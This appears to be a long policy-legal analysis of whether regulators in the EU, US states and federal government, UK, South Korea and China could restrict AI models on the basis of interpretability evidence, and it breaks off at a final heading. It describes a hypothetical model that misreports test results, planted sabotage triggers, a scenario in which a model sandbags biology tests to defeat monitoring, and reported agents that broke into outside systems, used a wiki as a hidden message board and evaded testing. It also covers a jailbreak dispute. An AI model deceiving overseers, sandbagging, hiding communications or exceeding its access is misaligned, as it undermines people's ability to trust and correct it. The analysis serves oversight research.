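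The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as its capabilities. The propensities it lists include misalignment with what humans intend, a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive, and resistance to having its goals changed. But the Code treats these as sources of systemic risk, so a developer or an official still has to connect the tendency to a large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of such harms includes loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

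"Harmful manipulation" fits the example model badly, because in the Code it concerns the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful people believe, and the model only misreports a test result. Loss of control fits better. People who supervise an agent rely on its reports to decide when to correct or stop it, so false reports weaken their supervision. A probability of 0.4% per session may still be too low to be a concern at the scale of the EU.

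The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming (attacks by testers), simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, like the 56 altered versions of Llama in the auditing benchmark. Interpretability is not among the examples, but the list is open. Under one appendix, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, developers should also use state-of-the-art methods that keep a model from deceiving its testers. Anthropic has already had to steer a model away from its awareness of being tested to learn how it really behaved. An official could argue that a developer with the same tools who never tried this has fallen short of the state of the art. The developer would reply that a method is not state of the art while researchers still dispute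 its reliability.

The provisions on access are more direct. Under the Code, developers should give evaluation teams the access they need, including activations and gradients (measures of how a change to each weight would alter the output) where appropriate. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The same provisions cover outside evaluators appointed by the developer. The Code promises independent researchers who study a model after its release free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards, but not specifically to its activations. These researchers could show that the example model gives false reports, but might never be able to run the deception probe.

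### From an alert to the weights

The scientific panel is the official body most likely to take an interpretability paper seriously. It has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs votes from at least a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which is 31 people if every seat is filled. They must state the facts and their reasons, and may rely on information they gathered themselves.

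"Reason to suspect" is an easy standard, and the example model meets it. The requirement of a "concrete identifiable risk" is harder to meet. If researchers found signs of a hidden goal but could not tell what the goal was, the panel would struggle to identify the risk, even though many people would find that case more alarming than false test reports. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, although Recital 163, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations.

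The Commission could use a request for information under Article 91 to obtain the probe's training examples, the threshold, the steering results and a sample of session logs. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply can lead to a fine. But a developer that never trained a probe would have no probe results to send, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could use such a request to make it run the experiment.

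Article 92 fills that gap by letting officials run the experiment themselves. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An *API* lets customers' software send text to a model and receive its answers. It normally does not expose the model's weights or activations, and Article 92 mentions neither.

The Commission settled most of the doubt in July 2026 with its rules for these proceedings, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may request access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not mention activations, but recording them for a probe inspects the model's state while it runs, and steering modifies that state. Officials may ask for every level of access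 that the developer's own employees have, and more. They can also have the developer switch off any logging of what they do, so that the company cannot see the test prompts and prepare the model for them.

A developer seems to have a weak argument that the Commission's implementing rules claim more than the Act allows, because "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase and the legislature expressly included source code, which companies guard closely. The developer could better object to the extent of the access, which must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Repeating the probe and the steering test on the example model requires activations from agentic sessions, and officials can record those on the developer's own servers without taking a copy of the weights.

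The Commission can appoint outside experts from a list, through a tender or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership or staff shared with a developer and any contract with one over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but interpretability is a small field, and developers employ or pay many of the people best able to check a deception probe. The developer under investigation may object to the choice.

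### Two readings of Article 93

Under Article 93, any measure the Commission requests must be "necessary and appropriate". Point (a) lets it request steps to comply with the general duties of model developers. Point (b) lets it request mitigation, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to" serious and substantiated concern. Point (c) lets it request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and adds no further condition. On the face of the text, the Commission needs more evidence to request mitigation than to request a recall.

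Point (c) can be read literally, as requiring no evaluation, because the legislature included that requirement in point (b) and left it out of point (c). The omission also makes practical sense, because point (c) applies even to models that pose no systemic risk, for instance when their developers persistently refuse to produce the documentation the Act requires. A condition about systemic risk would make no sense for those models. On this reading, the Commission could ask for the example model's withdrawal based on the outside team's paper if it could show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate.

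The other reading treats the three points as a sequence of increasing severity. Otherwise, officials who lacked the evidence for a mild measure could choose a harsh one instead, which would be strange. On this reading, "necessary" would mean that mitigation had failed or obviously could not work, and the Commission could rarely know that without having evaluated the model. The structured dialogue in the same article partly supports this reading, since it lets the developer offer its own remedy before the Commission requests a measure. But the AI Office "may" open such a dialogue and does not have to.

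No court appears to have chosen between them. The literal reading fits the words better, but it helps the Commission less than one might expect because every EU institution is bound by *proportionality*, a general principle of EU law. Judges test whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would achieve it equally well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit. Checking every agent's report against its log would address the false reports directly, and until that has been tried, a recall of the example model would almost certainly fail the second test. A restriction on agentic sessions in the EU might pass if the developer refused to add the check or if the check did not work.

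The readings would lead to different results mainly when the Commission had strong outside evidence but no time to produce its own. If a developer's engineers confirmed a planted trigger that sabotages code, and a government laboratory in another country repeated the result, the Commission could request withdrawal that week under the literal reading. Under the stricter reading, it would first have to evaluate the model, which might take a month or more.

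Under point (b), the concern must arise from the Commission's evaluation, so the outside team's paper can start the process but cannot support the request for mitigation. The Commission's experts would have to repeat the probe and the steering test, preferably with the missing control. But the standard is only a *concern* about a *risk*, so the evaluators need not conclude that the model is deceptive or that anyone will be harmed. As in the European case on insecticides and bees, sound work that leaves the main question open might be enough.

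"Substantiated" probably requires evidence that an expert outside the original team could check, which the replication would supply. "Serious" presumably refers to the size of the possible harm as well as the strength of the concern, and the example model's case is weaker on this requirement. A log check that linked the probe to real false reports would help show that the concern is substantiated, but would help only a little in showing that it is serious.

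If the AI Office opened a dialogue, the developer could offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action. This is a likely outcome for the example model. The developer would commit to the log comparison, and perhaps to regular reports on how often the comparison caught a false claim, without conceding that "deception" was the right word. The Commission could reopen the case if the developer broke its commitments.

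### Urgent orders and fines

The July regulation contains a faster route. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only "a prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that a breach is apparent at first sight but can still be rebutted.

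An interim order can rest on uncertain evidence, but the uncertainty must be about the developer's conduct. A model does not break any rule in the Act by containing a deception feature. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the example model's developer received the researchers' results and did not read them, the Commission could argue that it had failed to assess a risk. If the developer repeated the experiment, disagreed with the interpretation and recorded its reasons, there would be no obvious infringement, and an interim order would be hard to justify even if the probe's results were worrying.

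A developer could also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. Article 93 does not mention them, and Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings about fines. The Commission may not use implementing rules to add to the Act, and stopping the sale of a model goes well beyond a procedural arrangement. The Commission would presumably reply that the Act already allows it to request a withdrawal and that the regulation merely sets out when it can do so quickly. But the Act lets the Commission *request* measures, while the regulation lets it *order* them, so the developer could argue that the regulation adds a new power.

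Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access under Article 92, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. That is less than the hypothetical 2 billion dollar cost of a wrongful permanent halt used earlier, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but the paragraph that creates the power provides only for fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission could charge a developer daily until it complied. Business customers would probably put more pressure on the developer than the fine would, since few hospitals or banks would keep using a model that the Commission had asked its maker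 to recall.

The Commission must also give the developer a hearing before imposing a fine. Due process law governs the details of that hearing and of review by the EU courts.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

Developers could find a dangerous feature most easily before release, while they can still change the training. It is disputed whether the Commission has any power at that stage. Article 3 excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act's preamble says the duties on models should not apply to a developer's purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

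The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the question urgent. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, recounts that OpenAI's report on the incident found that a research model the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that an unreleased model falls outside the Act. The preamble partly supports this view, because a model that breaks into another company's computers has plainly affected other people, and a model that writes the code of a commercial product may be essential to that product. But the wording of the exclusion seems to describe a research model exactly. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases.

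Even if the Act covers such a model, Article 93(1)(c) would accomplish little. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability to others, so a developer could comply with all three and still run the model in its own laboratory. Only the request for mitigation could change what happens there. The example model is on the market, so its developer has no such argument.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

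Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. EU institutions pressed Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, but the company declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about the model's cyber risks, reportedly because of the short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the new powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

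The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower tool may matter a good deal for interpretability, because the engineers who train probes on a commercial model mostly work for its developer.

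Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received the August requests. Regnier said one strand concerned safety and security and another copyright and transparency. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. By 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Given the agency's remit, the tests presumably concern hacking and not hidden goals.

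On 11 September a journalist asked Regnier whether the Act provided a way to deal with the OpenAI incidents. He replied that the Commission could evaluate models and require mitigation and, in extreme cases "where necessary", could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Mentioning evaluation and mitigation first and limiting recall to extreme cases is closer to the stricter reading of Article 93 than to the literal one, though an answer at a press briefing does not bind the Commission.

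In October the AI Office sent questions directly to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

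The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Meanwhile, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with every available step, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

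The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one for each company that received a request in August. An interpretability evaluation would need people who can train a probe on an unfamiliar model, design the controls and defend the result against the developer's own specialists. The scientific panel and outside contractors could supply some of them, but the unit would have to divide its attention between any large evaluation and the hacking incidents.

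### Whether internal evidence alone would be enough

The Commission could lawfully open an evaluation of the example model because of the probe and the steering result, and it might well do so if the scientific panel issued an alert. The threshold is low, the model stays available during the evaluation, and the July regulation describes almost exactly the access that the experts would need. Before requesting mitigation, the Commission would have to repeat the findings. The log check would then take little effort and be much easier to explain to a judge than the internal evidence, so officials would have no good reason to skip it. Once they had run it, the case would no longer rest on internal evidence alone.

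A restriction or recall based purely on a model's internals is very unlikely. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems by July, and in early December the Commission was still reading the developers' answers. A regulator this cautious after real intrusions is very unlikely to withdraw a popular assistant because of a disputed classifier. The developers are mostly American, and Help Net Security noted when the powers began that enforcement could add to the Commission's already tense relations with them. A recall that is hard to explain to the public would also be an unattractive first use of the power.

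The comparison with the hacking incidents is somewhat unfair to the Commission, because part of the delay may come from the doubt over unreleased models, which would not arise for a model on sale. The Commission's November question about monitoring also suggests that officials know outputs may become a less reliable guide. If developers confirm that their models' written reasoning no longer reveals what the models are doing, the AI Office will have a stronger reason to request activations.

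A planted trigger is the finding most likely to persuade a cautious Commission to restrict a model. The Commission's evaluators could show any official the sabotage it causes, and if safety training failed to remove the trigger, no milder measure would work.

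## United States state laws and other national laws

The European Commission can at least ask a developer to withdraw a model. State officials in California, and from January 2027 in New York, can fine developers under laws on the most capable models, but those laws don't let them stop a model. Both legislatures first passed bills that would have let a judge do so, but neither took effect in that form. An interpretability finding could still cause a developer legal trouble in both states, mainly because the developer must publish a safety plan and follow it.

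### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's main statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties fall on *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. A company whose assistant has 100 million users probably exceeds both thresholds.

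The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
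- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The example model's false reports come closest to the third, because a user who believes a false report loses some control over the agent. But "evading" suggests more than misreporting a test result, and the single-incident rule is a bigger obstacle. If, hypothetically, the model runs 10 million agentic sessions a day, 0.4% of them contain a false report, and each false report costs somebody 100 dollars, the losses come to 4 million dollars a day. They reach 1 billion dollars in 250 days, although no single incident costs more than 100 dollars.

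Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a *frontier AI framework*, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

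Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most 1 million dollars per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in about every 26 minutes. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

SB 53 does not let the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or a judge stop a model. It provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. But it leaves remedies under other laws intact, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows the Attorney General to ask a judge to end an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. If the example model's developer advertised that its agents report their work accurately while holding test results that showed otherwise, the Attorney General could plausibly sue. The researchers'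 paper would help prove what the company knew. A judge would probably order the company to correct its advertising, or perhaps to check its agents' reports against their logs, before considering whether to order the model withdrawn.

### Deception as a reportable incident

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require that harm has occurred, such as a death after somebody steals the model's weights. The fourth, which does not require harm, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

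An internal finding without any such act would almost certainly not be enough. "Uses" implies that the model did something, and a direction in its activations shows at most that it could. An official might argue that a model is already using deception whenever its deception feature is active, but it is unclear whether that feature represents deception at all.

The example model fails on other grounds too. It misleads its users rather than its developer. The 11% rate appeared only when researchers steered the model to see whether it would give false reports, and that test is an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The 0.4% rate without steering has no clear connection to a catastrophe.

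Internal evidence is much more useful when a model has done something whose meaning is unclear. Suppose a model gives mostly wrong answers when a developer tests whether it could help design a pathogen. Researchers then find that it internally represents the right answers as it gives the wrong ones, and that its score rises sharply when they steer it away from its awareness of being tested. The wrong answers now look like an attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply, because the test was designed to measure knowledge of biology, not to elicit deception. The concealed ability also bears directly on the risk of a biological weapon. The wrong answers and the internal finding together might well meet the definition, though neither would be enough alone.

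The developer in this case could still delay its report by disputing the interpretation, because California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. New York's amended law makes such a delay harder because its 72-hour limit also starts once the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and a belief can be reasonable even when experts disagree.

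Outside researchers may report incidents directly to either state. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The office can pass a report to the federal government or another state agency, which may have powers the office lacks.

### The injunctions that California and New York dropped

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The table compares both bills with the laws that replaced them.

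| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | Replaced before it took effect | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban on releasing a model at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
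| Damage that counts | 500 million dollars or more | 1 billion dollars or more | Over 1 billion dollars | Over 1 billion dollars |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | 10 million dollars, then 30 million | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
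| Injunction against the developer | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Under the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a finding from inside a model could have supported a halt. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge, presumably on the ordinary civil standard, that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk. As in the Benzene case, the risk of harm could have been well below 50%. If engineers had confirmed a trigger that made a model sabotage a power grid's control software, the judge could have acted before any blackout occurred.

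The example model would probably have stayed on sale even under that version. Critical harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime also had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Interpretability might have provided evidence of whether a model's conduct resembled a deliberate fraud or a careless mistake, but the bill did not explain how a court should judge that.

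The 2025 version also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, while the amended law requires only summaries. For interpretability evidence, losing this requirement may matter nearly as much as losing the injunction. The UK AI Security Institute could trace the Apollo probe's inflated result to an apparent error only because the code was public.

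Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the bill on 19 December 2025, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's memorandum, which objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The objection was reasonable, since a developer could not have known in advance which probe result made a risk unreasonable. But lawmakers removed the ban instead of making it more specific. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

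Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a permit, but the statement mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the law does not allow officials to reject one because the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file pays 1,000 dollars a day. By contrast, California could bar Waymo from freeways because Waymo's permits depend on the safety of its cars.

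Two other powers could matter more. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may write rules requiring developers to submit additional reports, possibly including interpretability results. An older New York statute lets the Attorney General ask a judge to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A developer that kept ignoring its reporting duties might therefore face an injunction, although the judge would be acting on its conduct and not the contents of its model.

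### Breaking one's own safety plan

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. An interpretability finding would fit most naturally under the last of these three. Because the developer decides what to promise, it also largely decides how much proof is needed before it must act.

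Suppose the example model's developer had promised to investigate, within 30 days, any credible sign that a model deceives the people who oversee it. The researchers send in their probe and steering results, and 30 days later nobody at the company has looked at them. The Attorney General would have to show that the sign was credible and that the company did nothing, and could use emails and meeting records to prove the inaction. The Attorney General would not have to prove that the model has a deceptive goal. If the company had also promised to suspend agentic sessions during the investigation, the law would penalise it for leaving them running. Neither state's frontier law provides a more direct way to halt a model because of an internal finding.

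Companies can easily weaken this route. A developer that expects trouble can promise only to "consider" internal evidence. It can also rewrite its framework after an awkward finding, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The revision should not excuse an earlier breach, but it could help the developer avoid another.

The rules on false statements are harder to avoid. If the developer wrote in its next transparency report that it had found no sign of its models deceiving their overseers, the researchers' results could make that statement materially misleading. The rules would apply only if the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and the developer would have a defence if it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Developers may black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must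 keep the full text for five years.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is especially strong for promises about a model's internals, because customers can complain about a chatbot's bad behaviour but cannot tell when a company has stopped running a probe.

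In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one on independent organisations that can assess AI models and one creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### Illinois and the proposals for a shutdown power

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-model law when Governor JB Pritzker signed one on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that legislators modelled it on the California and New York bills, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) therefore probably overstates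 the law when it describes it as forcing the largest companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. Taken literally, that would reverse the burden of proof, and no developer could prove that a model has no hidden goals. The yearly audit could still matter a good deal for interpretability, because an auditor checking a company's promises might ask to see the probe results.

On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact these proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to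 move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

How useful such a power would be for acting on interpretability findings would depend on how the legislature defined an emergency. For example, a proposed California ballot measure, summarised by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm" and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a model's capabilities. Few internal findings would show that a catastrophe is imminent. A hidden goal might lead to harm next week, in five years or never. The planted trigger tied to the year 2024 would have been an exception, because anyone who knew about it also knew when the danger would begin.

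The power to delay a capability increase might suit interpretability evidence better than the power to shut a model down. The developer could keep selling the existing model while experts examined the new one, so a mistaken delay would do much less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

### Federal attempts to override state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute (*preemption*), and a court can strike one down as unconstitutional.

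By early December 2026, Congress had drafted bills but passed no such statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models. Another federal draft borrows California's thresholds for catastrophic risk. After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the results could bring a federal standard closer (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

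If Congress overrode state laws and gave a federal agency the power to block models, evidence found inside a model would matter more than it does now. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, a developer could ignore its own safety framework without risking even the 1 million dollar fine.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

The United Kingdom has some of the best interpretability expertise of any government but little power to act on what it finds. Its AI Security Institute, whose researchers rebuilt the Apollo probe, tests companies' models by agreement and cannot order a company to withdraw one. The government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

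Britain's data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data if it is satisfied that the company has broken data protection law. In October 2023 it threatened to do this to Snap, Snapchat's owner, because Snap had apparently not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI. The regulator closed the case in 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment. It had been ready to act on a poor risk assessment without proof of injury, which is encouraging for anyone who wants it to act on a finding from inside a model. But the finding would have to concern personal data, which would exclude false reports about software tests.

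South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. If the Minister of Science and ICT suspects a breach, officials can demand documents and investigate, and the minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. Such an order could come close to a suspension, but it would require proof that the company failed to meet its duties, not proof that the model contains a dangerous feature. If the example model's developer refused to assess the probe results, the minister could order it to do so. The fine for ignoring that order would be at most 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

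Chinese regulators need the least proof. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and they can suspend the service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. They can also have foreign services blocked.

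Officials in China could therefore ask for the example model's probe results as part of an explanation of its algorithm, and halt the service without showing that the probe detects deception. In practice, the rules focus on what a service tells the public, especially about politics, so a chatbot's answers would be far more likely to trigger a suspension than its activations. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model still in the laboratory.

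## United States federal power: the June 2026 suspension and the proposed tests

No federal statute in the United States regulates frontier models as such. But in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline for every customer in the world, which California and New York have no power to do. The department relied on export-control law and had published no rule on how much evidence it needed. Members of Congress have since proposed tests for future halts. Under those tests, whether a finding from inside a model could justify a halt would depend largely on the word "imminent".

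### From voluntary review to a compulsory licence

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers, and participation is voluntary.

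Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, a week later. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, including in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. This one covered access to either model by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter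 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

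### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. The two sides described this result very differently.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging.

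Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said the government had so far given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

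Anthropic then tested whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. In the Amazon report, the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and rival models from the United States and China, and all eight produced the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the capability was already widely available.

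Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but anyone with access to those models can repeat the comparison. Sacks's description could also be literally true, since working exploit code is part of a weapon whichever model writes it. The disagreement was about marginal risk, meaning how much danger Fable 5 added beyond what attackers could already do. The Cato Institute pointed out that if cyber capability was the reason for the order, the government should also have written to other developers with comparable models. The government reportedly had no plans to do so.

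All the evidence in this case was behavioural, consisting of prompts and the model's answers. Experts could read it without special training but still disagreed about what it showed. The government passed on at least part of it orally, and no published standard of proof applied. An official with an interpretability finding would have had an even harder time resolving the dispute, because each model has its own activations. To compare eight models, researchers would have to train a separate probe for each and then show that all the probes measured the same thing.

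### How the controls ended

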